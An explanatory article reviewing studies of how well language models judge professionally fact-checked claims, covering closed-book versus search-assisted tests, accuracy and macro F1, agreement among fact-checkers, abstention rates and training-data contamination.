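# How accurately language models judge fact-checked claims from memory, and what retrieval changes

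## Claims, verdicts and the two ways of asking a model

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a factual claim is true. Much recent work on it uses large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. A model can judge a claim from memory, using only what it learned in training, or with documents supplied to it, such as search results or a published fact-check. A verdict is the label that a human or machine checker gives a claim. Researchers score a model by comparing its verdict with the reference verdict, which is the one human fact-checkers or annotators gave the same claim.

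### What a fact-checking organisation does with a claim

Duke Reporters' Lab (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. The projects' methods differ in detail, but *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of 118,112 fact-checks from 39 organisations, describes a common sequence in which the checker picks a claim that needs investigation, gathers evidence, and assesses the claim against it. The result is usually an article with a verdict.

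Many tests of language models use claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site founded in 2007. It does not check opinions, and it favours statements that are significant, potentially misleading and likely to be repeated. PolitiFact says that a reporter looks for data and contacts the speaker and outside experts before anyone considers the rating. The reporter then proposes a rating to a panel of at least three editors, according to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checking*.

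PolitiFact rated the claim "Members of Congress gave themselves a 21% pay raise" Mostly False. The claim was wrong, since congressional salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact chose Mostly False over False because a 2022 spending bill had raised the budgets that members use to run their offices. Mostly False is the fourth of PolitiFact's six labels. The table below paraphrases their definitions, and its last column shows how researchers usually classify each label when they want only two categories.

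| PolitiFact label | Meaning | On a true/false scale |
|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing | true |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information | true |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or context | no fixed place |
| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts | false |
| False | Not accurate | false |
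| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous | false |

Studies treat PolitiFact's middle rating, Half True, differently. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, grouped the two labels at each end and left Half True out of both groups. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, counted it with the deceptive statements. Two studies that report results on "true or false" PolitiFact claims can therefore cover different sets of claims, or assign different answers to the same ones.

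Some organisations, such as Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy, publish verdicts of a sentence or more instead of using a scale, according to *Show Me the Work* (2025), an interview study with fact-checkers. Anyone who wants to pool such verdicts has to convert them to a common scale. Altuncu and colleagues matched 68 short verdicts to six standard ratings by hand, which covered 72,309 fact-checks, and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier was right 84.9% of the time on held-out examples, and the researchers reviewed its least confident predictions themselves. So in a large pooled collection, some of the reference verdicts treated as human were assigned by a classifier based on a fact-checker's article.

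AVeriTeC is a dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 5,783 claims and four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence. These labels describe how the evidence bears on a claim, while PolitiFact's grade how true it is, so neither set can be converted exactly into the other. A claim rated Half True, for example, might have consistent evidence behind it but leave out something important. "Not enough evidence" can be the correct answer in AVeriTeC, but a model that gives this answer for a PolitiFact claim is declining to give a verdict.

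### Closed-book is not the same as zero-shot

Papers on this subject often describe a test as "zero-shot", which means that the prompt contains no example claims with their correct verdicts for the model to imitate. "Closed-book" means that the model is given no outside evidence, only the claim and perhaps its speaker and date. The two properties are independent, so a zero-shot test doesn't necessarily require the model to answer from memory.

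The confusion matters in practice because some well-known results use one name for both kinds of test. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models PolitiFact claims, each with the name of whoever made it, in what they call a zero-shot setting. For an ordinary model such as GPT-4o, that was a closed-book test. The search-enabled version of GPT-4o received the same prompt but could search the web before answering, so its "zero-shot" score reflects both what the model had learned and what the search found. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, is still closed-book if it has no search tool. Usmanova and colleagues separated the two tests by running zero-shot Llama models once on the claim alone and once with retrieved passages.

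### Retrieval in outline

Retrieval means finding documents related to a claim and placing them in the prompt before the model answers. The process has the same three basic steps in every product and paper.

The system first turns the claim into a query. DeVerna and colleagues used a template consisting of the speaker's name, the word "claimed" and the statement. Other systems have a language model write one or more sets of search terms.

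The retrieval system then ranks the available documents by how well they match the query. Older methods such as BM25 score a document by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for document length. Newer methods convert the query and the documents into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings, and rank the documents by their closeness to the query. DeVerna and colleagues ranked 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles this way. These summaries are an example of curated context, meaning documents from a chosen and quality-controlled collection instead of the open web. Each summary also stated PolitiFact's verdict.

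Finally, the system puts the best-ranked documents into the prompt, and the model gives its verdict. DeVerna and colleagues tried including the top three, six or nine documents.

A wrong verdict can start at any of these steps. The query may miss what the claim is about, the ranking may favour a page that shares only the claim's vocabulary, or the model may misinterpret a good document. To separate search errors from judgement errors, researchers sometimes skip the first two steps and give the model gold evidence, the documents that human annotators attached to the claim. They also score the ranking separately, by measuring how often the right document appears among the top few results. Some recent systems run the steps in a loop, so the model can trigger another search when its confidence in a verdict is low. Outside researchers can't see this loop in a commercial chatbot, and may see little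 more than the links in its answer.

### Accuracy and macro F1

The simplest score is accuracy:

accuracy = claims where the model's verdict equals the reference verdict ÷ all claims

Fact-checkers look for suspicious claims rather than choosing claims at random. In Lee and colleagues' collection, only 10.95% of PolitiFact's articles had a verdict of True or Mostly True, compared with 28.65% at Snopes, another American site. A model can therefore score well on such material by leaning towards false verdicts.

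Precision and recall expose this, because they look at one label at a time:

precision = claims the model correctly gave the label ÷ all claims to which it gave the label

recall = claims the model correctly gave the label ÷ all claims whose reference verdict is that label

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

macro F1 = sum of the F1 scores of all labels ÷ number of labels

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low unless both are reasonably high. Macro F1 weights every label equally, however rare it is.

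If 80 of 100 claims are false and 20 are true, a model that always answers "false" has an accuracy of 80%. For the label "false", precision is 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80 and recall is 80 ÷ 80 = 1, so F1 is 1.6 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.89. For the label "true", the model identifies none of the 20 claims, so recall is 0. Precision is undefined because the model never uses the label, and by convention F1 is 0. The macro F1, which is the average of the two F1 scores, is 0.44. With PolitiFact's proportions, and everything below Mostly True counted as false, the same model would reach 89% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.47.

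With six labels the penalty is larger, because a model that always gives the same answer scores zero on five of them and its macro F1 cannot exceed one sixth, about 0.17. A macro F1 of 0.3 is therefore poor on PolitiFact's full scale but better than a fixed answer, while on a true/false scale it is very poor. Scores on different scales are not comparable, and neither are accuracy and macro F1 on the same scale. Usmanova and colleagues note that label imbalance can make the two differ by as much as 20 points for one model.

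### How often human fact-checkers agree

In all of these measures, "accuracy" means agreement with a human judgement rather than directly with the truth. Several of the fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* struggled to explain how they get from evidence to verdict, and one put it down to instinct. If two competent organisations would label the same claim differently, a model that agrees with one will be marked wrong when scored against the other. Agreement between fact-checkers therefore roughly indicates how high a model could score on judgement alone.

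Lee and colleagues made the largest direct comparison, using text-matching software to find 749 Snopes fact-checks from 2016 to 2022 with a counterpart at PolitiFact. After they merged Pants on Fire with False, the two sites gave the same rating in 69.6% of cases. Collapsing the ratings to real or fake raised this only to 74.2%. The researchers then examined the 228 differing ratings by hand. In 98 cases, Snopes had used a label that PolitiFact does not have, such as Miscaptioned or Satire. In 57, the software had paired claims that were not really the same. Another 59 differed in emphasis. For example, Snopes rated the claim that Congress had raised its own salary False and PolitiFact rated it Mostly False, though both agreed that it had not. Timing explained 13 more. The remaining case was a real contradiction, over whether a remark by Ben Carson about voter fraud referred to immigrants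 or to anyone.

Without the mismatched pairs and the labels that have no equivalent, 521 of the remaining 594 ratings agree, or about 88%. That is probably the most generous estimate the data support. The two sites were not working independently. PolitiFact rated a rumour about the rapper DMX and a COVID-19 vaccine False three days after Snopes rated it Unproven, and cited the Snopes article. Both sites also label most of what they check as false, so they would agree fairly often by chance.

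Smaller studies found less agreement between fact-checkers. Altuncu and colleagues report that Lim (2018) found matching verdicts from PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on 49 of 77 shared claims (64%), and that a study of five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 election found matches on 97 of 142 (68%).

Markowitz and colleagues also compared PolitiFact with the *Post*, which dropped its Fact Checker column after July 2025. They took statements that Donald Trump made as president and compared PolitiFact's labels with the *Post*'s "Pinocchios", a scale from one for shading the facts to four for a "whopper". Across the 109 statements with both ratings, the correlation was a moderate 0.45. The two nearly always agreed about statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the Pinocchios for its Half True statements were scattered almost at random. The researchers found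 near-complete agreement on whether statements were true or false. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True, only one appeared in the *Post*'s database of false and misleading claims. The design makes this agreement look stronger, because the database held no statements that the *Post* considered true and so could not show where PolitiFact had rated such statements false. The design may also have lowered the correlation, because the database left out one-Pinocchio ratings, and a narrower range tends to weaken a correlation.

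Individual fact-checkers agree less than organisations do. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, had three professionals research 207 news articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking and rate each as true, misleading, false or can't tell. All three chose the same rating for 49.3% of the articles and two of the three did for another 42.0%, so an average pair agreed on about 63%. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.38. The professionals' more detailed accuracy scores also correlated less well on political articles (0.56) than on the rest (0.69). The professionals had no panel of editors to settle doubtful cases, and an algorithm had picked the articles, whereas an organisation can skip claims it doesn't expect to resolve.

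Experts also disagree in more recent work. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts who verified claims reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39, on a scale that reads much like kappa. A senior fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had marked false and the experts had marked true, and found that in 60% of them the AI was either right or had found a real ambiguity. Agreement is better when everyone looks at the same material. In *Ev2R* (2024), annotators chose verdicts for AVeriTeC claims while rating the evidence that automated systems had retrieved, and they reached an alpha of 0.73. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but it seems likely that a good part of human disagreement comes from which evidence people find and how strictly they read the claim.

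A model's ceiling depends on the scale. On a true/false scale, it is close to 100% for clear claims that don't belong in the middle, so disagreement among fact-checkers can't explain a model's frequent errors on them. On a scale of five or six labels, an independent judge who matched PolitiFact's exact label 65 to 75% of the time would do about as well as another professional organisation, and anything near 90% would be remarkable. A model that scores higher than that has probably learned PolitiFact's particular grading habits or had access to its verdicts in training or in the prompt. These figures are simple match rates. None of these studies calculated a macro F1 between organisations, but it would probably be lower, because human disagreement is greatest around Half True and macro F1 gives that label as much weight as False.

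## GPT-4's accuracy from memory, and with search results added

### Tests of ChatGPT in 2023

Researchers began testing ChatGPT on professionally checked claims within months of its release in late 2022. In *Leveraging ChatGPT for Efficient Fact-Checking*, Hoes, Altay and Bermeo (2023) gave it 12,784 PolitiFact statements to judge without evidence. *An Empirical Study of Using ChatGPT for Fact Verification Task* (2023) notes that their prompt asked for clear words such as "true" and "false", which left little room for verdicts in between. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT judged 72% of the statements correctly.

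Later papers disagree about where the other 28% fell. Saju and colleagues write that ChatGPT did better on true statements than on false ones. Quelle and Bovet (2024), in *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, cite the same study for the opposite pattern, which is the one most later tests found.

Caramancion (2023), in *News Verifiers Showdown*, asked four chatbots to rate 100 news items as true, false, or partially true/false, and compared their answers with the ratings of independent fact-checkers. GPT-4 got 71 right, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing AI got 64 each, and GPT-3.5 got 62. Bard and Bing could use the web, so only the two OpenAI models answered from memory. All the items dated from September 2021 or earlier, so that they fell within the period covered by the OpenAI models' training data. With 100 items, each score has a margin of error of about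 nine points either way, so GPT-4's lead is only suggestive.

Other tests from that year found lower accuracy. *Can ChatGPT fact-check?* (Abels, 2023) reports PolitiFact's own trial on 40 of its fact-checks, where ChatGPT gave the same rating as PolitiFact half of the time. Węcel and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on 4,770 claims with six different prompts and found accuracy close to random guessing, according to a summary by Editing Research, a website for editors. Part of the variation in these results comes from the number of answers allowed, so 50% on PolitiFact's six ratings is not obviously worse than 72% on true or false.

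### The same claims with and without Google

Quelle and Bovet's experiment is more informative than these because they ran the same models on the same claims with and without search. They sampled 3,000 claims, 500 for each of the six labels, from a database of 21,152 PolitiFact fact-checks from 2007 to 2022. In this sample, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on true or false and 17% on the exact label.

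In the closed-book condition, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the statement, the speaker and the date. They could answer with one of the six labels or with "uncertain".

In the other condition, the models could also search Google. Quelle and Bovet used a framework called ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning in text and calling a tool. The model wrote a query based on the claim and received ten results, each with a title, a link and a short extract. It then either gave its verdict or wrote another query. If it had given no verdict after three rounds, the researchers ended the search and asked for a final answer based on what it had found. They also tried adding the most relevant parts of the full web pages, selected with BM25, but this brought no improvement.

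They removed PolitiFact's own pages from the results. Other fact-checkers' articles, and news stories that repeated PolitiFact's verdict, could presumably still get through.

The first table shows accuracy on a true/false scale. Quelle and Bovet counted Half True as true, so a model was right about a Half True claim if it answered Half True, Mostly True or True. The bottom row is the unweighted average of the six rows above it.

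| PolitiFact label | GPT-3.5, closed-book | GPT-3.5, search | GPT-4, closed-book | GPT-4, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pants on Fire | 92.2% | 93.4% | 91.8% | 93.9% |
| False | 81.6% | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.1% |
| Mostly False | 79.6% | 71.1% | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| Half True | 36.2% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 67.3% |
| Mostly True | 42.4% | 67.3% | 79.3% | 80.9% |
| True | 49.1% | 67.6% | 71.3% | 84.9% |
| Average | 63.5% | 73.3% | 75.2% | 78.2% |

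The second table covers the same experiment but counts a verdict as right only if it matches PolitiFact's exact label.

| PolitiFact label | GPT-3.5, closed-book | GPT-3.5, search | GPT-4, closed-book | GPT-4, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pants on Fire | 25.8% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 12.2% |
| False | 64.2% | 86.3% | 47.5% | 55.8% |
| Mostly False | 8.8% | 10.7% | 50.0% | 40.8% |
| Half True | 2.8% | 0.0% | 11.6% | 3.6% |
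| Mostly True | 9.4% | 36.8% | 59.9% | 61.1% |
| True | 37.1% | 33.8% | 22.2% | 33.0% |
| Average | 24.7% | 27.9% | 36.7% | 34.4% |

From memory, GPT-4 was about 12 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3.5 on both scales. Its advantage on the true-or-false scale came from true claims. GPT-3.5 leaned heavily towards false verdicts and recognised only 43% of the claims in the three true categories, compared with 68% for GPT-4. On the three false categories, GPT-3.5 was slightly ahead, at 84% to 83%.

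Search corrected much of GPT-3.5's lean toward judging claims false. Its accuracy on the true side rose by about 20 points, while its average accuracy on the false side did not change. GPT-4, which had less room to improve, gained 10 points on the true side and lost 4 on the false side, mainly on Mostly False claims, for a net gain of 3 points.

That net figure depends on the even mix of labels. GPT-4 would have scored lower with search than without it if fewer than about 29% of the claims had come from the true side, with the labels on each side still in equal numbers. Fact-checkers rate far more claims false than true, so their output is usually closer to that mix than to an even split.

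Quelle and Bovet write in their conclusion that the models averaged 63 to 75% accuracy from memory and rose above 80% and 89% for "non-ambiguous verdicts" with search. The higher figures match the averages for only two labels, Pants on Fire and True, on which the models already scored 71% and 82% from memory. The gain on these clearest claims is therefore 8 to 10 points, about half the difference between the two pairs of figures in the conclusion.

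### Why search didn't help GPT-4 find the exact label

GPT-4's accuracy on the six-label scale fell from 36.7% to 34.4% when it could search. The 2.3-point drop could be chance, so the safest conclusion is that search didn't improve overall accuracy. But its scores on individual labels did change, rising by 11 points on True and 8 on False, and falling by 17 on Pants on Fire, 9 on Mostly False and 8 on Half True.

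With search, GPT-4 put 67% of Half True claims on the true side, up from 52%, but it labelled fewer than 4% of them Half True, so it must have called most of them Mostly True or True. Those verdicts are errors on the six-label scale, but they count as correct on the true/false scale because Quelle and Bovet grouped Half True with the true labels. If they had grouped it with the false labels, as Markowitz and colleagues did, the same change in GPT-4's verdicts would have lowered its score. When Half True is left out, GPT-4's average over the other five labels rises only slightly with search, from 79.8% to 80.3%. GPT-3.5's gain depends less on how Half True is grouped, since its average over those five labels rises from 69.0% to 77.6%.

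Much of GPT-4's small gain from search comes from a scoring convention. Search seems to have shifted its verdicts toward the true end of the scale, which made it more accurate on true and Half True claims but less accurate on Mostly False ones.

Search results may have this effect because a web search for a Mostly False claim will often find its element of truth, which concerns a real event or number. The critical facts that the claim leaves out may not share any words with it, and a model that reads ten short extracts can easily miss them. Quelle and Bovet's simpler explanation is that the middle labels are ambiguous. That accounts for low scores on those labels in both conditions, but it doesn't explain why scores fell when the model had more information.

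GPT-4 put about 92% of Pants on Fire claims on the false side from memory and 94% with search. But the label means that PolitiFact's editors found a claim ridiculous as well as false, and search results don't show that judgment once PolitiFact's own page is removed. With search, GPT-3.5 gave the label to none of the Pants on Fire claims.

With or without search, GPT-4's match rate was far below the 65 to 75% that another professional organisation would probably reach. However, an even mix of labels would be harder for humans too.

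### How many claims got a verdict

Quelle and Bovet allowed the answer "uncertain" but don't explain how they scored it. If they had counted it as an error, every percentage would be a share of 500 claims, and so a multiple of 0.2. Most of the published figures aren't (92.19%, for example), so they must have left some claims out. The true-or-false and exact-label scores don't always cover the same claims either. For Pants on Fire claims, GPT-4 scored 91.80% on true or false and 28.94% on the exact label from memory, and no single number of claims up to 500 can produce both percentages.

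The number of missing claims may be large. Quelle and Bovet write that GPT-4, working from memory, predicted that a claim was false in 22.89% of cases, compared with 58.2% for GPT-3.5. The accuracy figures imply much more than that. GPT-4 put 82.9% of the false-side claims and 32.5% of the true-side claims on the false side, which averages 57.7%. The same calculation gives 71.0% for GPT-3.5. If the lower figures are shares of all 3,000 claims, and each model abstained equally often on both sides, then:

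GPT-4's coverage = 22.89 ÷ 57.7 ≈ 40%

GPT-3.5's coverage = 58.2 ÷ 71.0 ≈ 82%

Coverage here means the share of claims on which a model gave a verdict. On this reading, GPT-4 gave no verdict on 60% of claims, and its 75% accuracy applies only to the rest. It would have given a correct true-or-false verdict on about 30% of all claims.

"False" in that sentence may instead mean only the single label False, without Mostly False and Pants on Fire. The accuracy tables are consistent with GPT-4 having used that label for roughly 8% to 38% of claims, and GPT-3.5 for roughly 11% to 62%. Both published figures fall within those ranges even if neither model abstained. The 22.89% figure therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4 abstained on many claims, and nothing in the paper settles whether it did.

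If GPT-4 did abstain often, the comparison between memory and search is harder to interpret. With search, the model might attempt difficult claims that it would otherwise have declined. Its accuracy could then change little even if it gave many more correct verdicts, and the 3-point gain would understate the benefit of search. Checking this would require the number of "uncertain" answers in each condition.

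Saju and colleagues tested five models on 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages, and GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, declined to classify 43% of them. Its reported accuracy was 73.31%, the highest of the five. That figure must cover only the claims it answered, because a model that declines 43% of claims can be right about at most 57% of the total. GPT-4o therefore gave correct verdicts on about 42% of the collection. The smallest Llama 3.1 model in the test was less accurate, at 62.73%, but declined only 10.36% of claims. If both accuracy figures were calculated in the same way, it gave correct verdicts on about 56% of the collection, more than GPT-4o.

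### Two errors with search, and two successes

Quelle and Bovet describe four searches in detail, two of which ended in the wrong verdict.

In one failure, the model judged a claim that the Obama administration had paid a ransom to Iran. It found information about a payment but nothing that conclusively established its purpose, and it answered Half True. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False because the payment was not necessarily a ransom. The disagreement seems to have been about how to rate a claim whose central accusation lacks proof, rather than about the facts. PolitiFact counted the lack of proof against the claim, while the model chose a middle rating. The two labels are adjacent on PolitiFact's scale, but one counts as true and the other as false, so the model's verdict was wrong on both the full scale and the true-or-false one.

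The other was about whether a beer brand is American. The model found pages indicating that the company was American and answered False, but the statement was true because foreign investors had bought the company. (The statement must therefore have been that the brand was not American, although Quelle and Bovet's description leaves this unclear.) The search found pages about the brand's American identity, which match the claim's wording well, but missed the change of ownership. A further query about the owner might have found it, but the model had no sign that anything was missing. The pages seemed to answer the question directly, so they made the wrong verdict look well supported.

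In one successful case, the model checked Donald Trump's claim that Ted Cruz was mathematically out of the race for the Republican nomination. It looked up the delegate count and answered Mostly True, as PolitiFact had. Search works best for claims like this because they depend on a number that many pages report.

The other success was closer to the Iran case. The claim was that Trump's driver "did burnouts" during a race. The model found reports of a lap around the track but no mention of burnouts, and correctly rejected the claim. In effect, it treated missing evidence as a reason to answer false, which it had not done with the ransom claim. That inference works when an event would have attracted wide coverage, but it gives the wrong answer when a claim is true and obscure. A model that reads only short extracts can't easily tell these situations apart.

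Quelle and Bovet found no drop in accuracy for claims made after the models' training cutoff. They also ran a separate multilingual experiment with GPT-3.5.

### Newer models without search

Models have improved greatly since 2023, but their accuracy from memory on PolitiFact claims has not risen to match. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) tested models without retrieval. They mainly studied whether a model doubts a claim more when the person posting it has a lower-status job, but they also measured accuracy on the claims alone. On 10 October 2026 they sent 800 PolitiFact claims to seven commercial models: three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5), three from OpenAI (GPT-5.5, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and the older GPT-4o) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The claims came from the two labels at each end of PolitiFact's scale, leaving out Half True and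 Mostly False, and the models had to answer true or false.

AlDahoul and Zaki report balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares:

balanced accuracy = (share of true claims called true + share of false claims called false) ÷ 2

A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 0.79. GPT-5.4 mini scored lowest, at 0.62, just below Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.63. The two lowest-scoring models labelled 68 to 70% of the true claims false, so they must have labelled more than 90% of the false claims correctly. GPT-3.5 had shown the same tendency to label claims false three years earlier.

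The same calculation for Quelle and Bovet's closed-book GPT-4, restricted to the same four labels, gives 0.83, which is higher than the score of any of the seven models tested in 2026. The 2023 test was easier in several ways, so this does not show that models have become worse. Quelle and Bovet told GPT-4 who had made each statement and when, while AlDahoul and Zaki's prompt contained only the text of the claim. Without a date, nobody can be sure whether a statement about something like a state's revenue from slot machines was accurate. GPT-4 could also answer "uncertain", and may have avoided its hardest cases that way.

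AlDahoul and Zaki also switched reasoning off or set it to low effort for the 2026 models, so the scores reflect almost immediate answers and are not the models' best closed-book performance. DeVerna and colleagues included models that reason at length in their PolitiFact test.

Knowing who made a claim can also bias a model's verdict. AlDahoul and Zaki showed the models some claims with a note that the poster had two earlier posts rated false. Six of the models rated claims from 0 (certainly true) to 100 (certainly false), and adding the note raised their ratings of the same claims by 1.3 to 7.0 points. GPT-4o, which the researchers measured differently, also became more likely to answer false. When a closed-book test names a politician whom PolitiFact often rates False, some of the model's accuracy may therefore come from the politician's reputation. Neither this study nor Quelle and Bovet's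 measured how much.

Results were similar on a larger set of PolitiFact claims. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini rated how misleading 2,159 claims were, apparently from the text alone. The average rating was 0.914 for false and mostly false claims and 0.727 for true and mostly true ones, so the model rated even accurate claims as fairly misleading. When the researchers counted every claim rated above 0.86 as false, the macro F1 was 0.698. The model identified 92.3% of the false claims but only 52.2% of the true ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.72. A similar analysis with a cut-off of 0.742 reached a macro F1 of 0.725 and identified 65.7% of the true claims.

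About 91% of these claims were false or mostly false, so always answering "false" would have been slightly more accurate than GPT-5.4 mini with the 0.86 cut-off, which was about 89% accurate. But the model's macro F1 was far higher than the 0.48 that always answering "false" would score. The researchers derived their cut-offs from the same PolitiFact claims they tested the model on, which usually inflates results a little.

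Scores outside PolitiFact vary more. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports closed-book scores for GPT-4.1 of 83.4 on AVeriTeC and 71.5 on X-Fact, a multilingual collection of fact-checked claims. The paper's retrieval-based method scored lower on AVeriTeC, at 77.0, but the two results come from different models. Usmanova and colleagues made the comparison within a single model, Claude Opus 4.8, which also did better with the claim alone than with retrieved passages.

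The lowest recent scores come from claims that no fact-checker had published a verdict on. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, asked eleven language models about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, and split the models' answers into individual claims. Professional annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. On 1,738 of these claims, closed-book GPT-5.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.549 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.600, compared with 0.313 for random guessing. Telling the models the date for which the labels held made almost no difference to either score.

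Part of this weakness comes from the labels. The annotators gave about a third of the claims the verdict "not enough information" because they couldn't settle them from a fixed set of up to ten web pages. A closed-book model can't know what those pages contained, and it may correctly remember a fact that they left out. The language may also have contributed. The lack of published fact-checks could matter more, because the models could not have learned the verdicts from them, as they could have with PolitiFact's claims.

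## Recalling a published verdict or judging the claim

A correct closed-book verdict doesn't show how the model reached it. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collects 901 fact-checked claims from the last quarter of 2025. One is that UK residents over 60 can get a free lifetime exemption from the television licence. This is false because, since 2020, the BBC has paid for free licences only for households with someone over 75 who receives Pension Credit, a state benefit. A model could answer "false" for three different reasons.

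A language model that judges a claim correctly may have learned the verdict from a published fact-check of the same rumour. This is a form of training-data contamination, in which a model's training data contains material from the test. A model that depends on remembered verdicts should do well on old claims and badly on new ones, except where a new claim repeats an old rumour.

The model may have learned the licence rules themselves, from news stories or government pages. It should then also be able to judge new claims that depend on old facts, but it would have no basis for judging a claim about last week's vote.

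A model may instead rely on cues that a claim is false. An offer of something free for life resembles many hoaxes, some speakers have a poor record for accuracy, and most of the claims that fact-checkers publish on are false. Because these cues work as well after the training cutoff as before it, a model that depends on them should keep its accuracy on new claims as long as most of them are false, but it will reject true claims that look like hoaxes.

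### Accuracy before and after the training cutoff

The most common test compares a model's accuracy on claims from before and after its training cutoff. The training data lacks both the published verdicts on newer claims and the facts behind them, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the model had been using one or the other, but the test can't show which.

Quelle and Bovet found no sudden drop in accuracy for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 after September 2021, when both models' training data officially ended. Accuracy rose over time, with and without search. They suggested that OpenAI's later updates, which used human feedback, had given the models knowledge of more recent events.

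This possibility explains little of the pattern, because the rise began long before the cutoff, and updates made in 2022 or 2023 would not obviously help with claims from the early 2010s. Updates also don't always help. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 56.0% on a set of older PolitiFact claims, compared with 66.5% for the March version with the same prompt.

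Saju and colleagues provide better evidence against the explanation. They tested a version of GPT-4o dated 13 May 2024, with a cutoff of October 2023, on claims from August 2024 to February 2025. OpenAI intends dated versions to stay unchanged, so later updates should not have affected the results. Among the claims it answered, GPT-4o correctly judged 83.5% of those about events after its cutoff and 81.7% of the others. However, it answered only 917 of the 1,970 claims about later events, so it gave correct verdicts on about 39% of them.

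A change in the mix of labels is a simpler explanation for the missing drop. Pelrine and colleagues collected 1,957 PolitiFact claims from late September 2021 to mid-November 2022, and 85% of them had one of the three false labels. Quelle and Bovet's sample had equal numbers of each label overall, but not necessarily in each year. If GPT-4's closed-book accuracy on each label had stayed as Quelle and Bovet measured it, moving from an even mix to Pelrine and colleagues' mix would have raised its overall accuracy from 75% to 83%. GPT-3.5, which was more biased towards false verdicts, would have gone from 64% to 77%. The mix must have shifted less within Quelle and Bovet's sample, because they sampled the rarer true claims at a higher rate, but the shift could still have hidden a real loss of knowledge.

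Recent claims may also be easier for other reasons. Saju and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for language, style and label, and found that the odds of GPT-3.5 judging a claim correctly rose by about 10% with each later year. They don't identify the cause.

Quelle and Bovet's design also makes a drop hard to see. Their main curves are one-year rolling averages, which spread any abrupt change over many months. Only about a year of their data falls after the cutoff, probably fewer than 300 of the 3,000 claims.

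A model's training cutoff is approximate. OpenAI said only that the "vast majority" of GPT-4's data ended in September 2021. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates where a model's training data ends by asking about recent events, because developers don't always declare a date and a declared one may be unreliable. Outside fact-checking, *Test of Time* (2025) also found no drop in accuracy after eight models' differing training cutoffs, using research-level mathematics and physics questions spanning 26 months.

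### LIAR-New

Pelrine and colleagues built their collection, LIAR-New, to make it unlikely that GPT-4 had been trained on the verdicts. The name comes from LIAR, an older set of nearly 13,000 PolitiFact claims. They gave GPT-4 only the text of each statement, without the speaker or the date, and asked it to answer 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false.

GPT-4 was right about 81.2% of the LIAR-New claims, compared with 66.5% of the older LIAR claims, but its F1 score rose only from 0.665 to 0.688. LIAR has a fairly even mix of labels, whereas 85% of LIAR-New claims are false if Half True counts as true, as it usually does in work with LIAR. A model that always answered "false" would therefore have been more accurate than GPT-4 on LIAR-New, but its macro F1 would have been only 0.46. GPT-4 could therefore distinguish true claims from false ones to some extent, even when the claims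 came after its cutoff.

Pelrine and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was using general knowledge of older events and perhaps making educated guesses about newer ones. That is plausible, but a claim with a recent date may repeat an older rumour. Among the older LIAR claims that a trained classifier judged correctly and GPT-4 did not, they found some that directly matched claims in the classifier's training data.

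### New claims that depend on old facts

He et al. measured how often a newly published claim depends on what a model already knows. They asked six models to write a fact-checking article from memory about each of their 901 claims. They then extracted the pieces of evidence from the model's article and the professional one, and compared the two sets. They classified a claim as potentially contaminated for a model if the sets matched closely enough on three measures of similarity.

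The share ranged from 17.1% of claims for GPT-5.2 to 29.3% for Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba. These are rough estimates, since the best of the measures that were checked against human judgement agreed with it on 82% of a sample. Qwen's training cutoff is unknown, so its training data may include some of the fact-checks themselves.

The television licence claim passed the threshold for all six models. A model-written article correctly stated that the age was 75, not 60, and that people over 75 also had to be receiving certain benefits. GPT-5.2's training data ended in August 2025 and the claim dates from November, so the model could not have learned the verdict from that fact-check. Its training data could have included the rule or an earlier article about a similar rumour.

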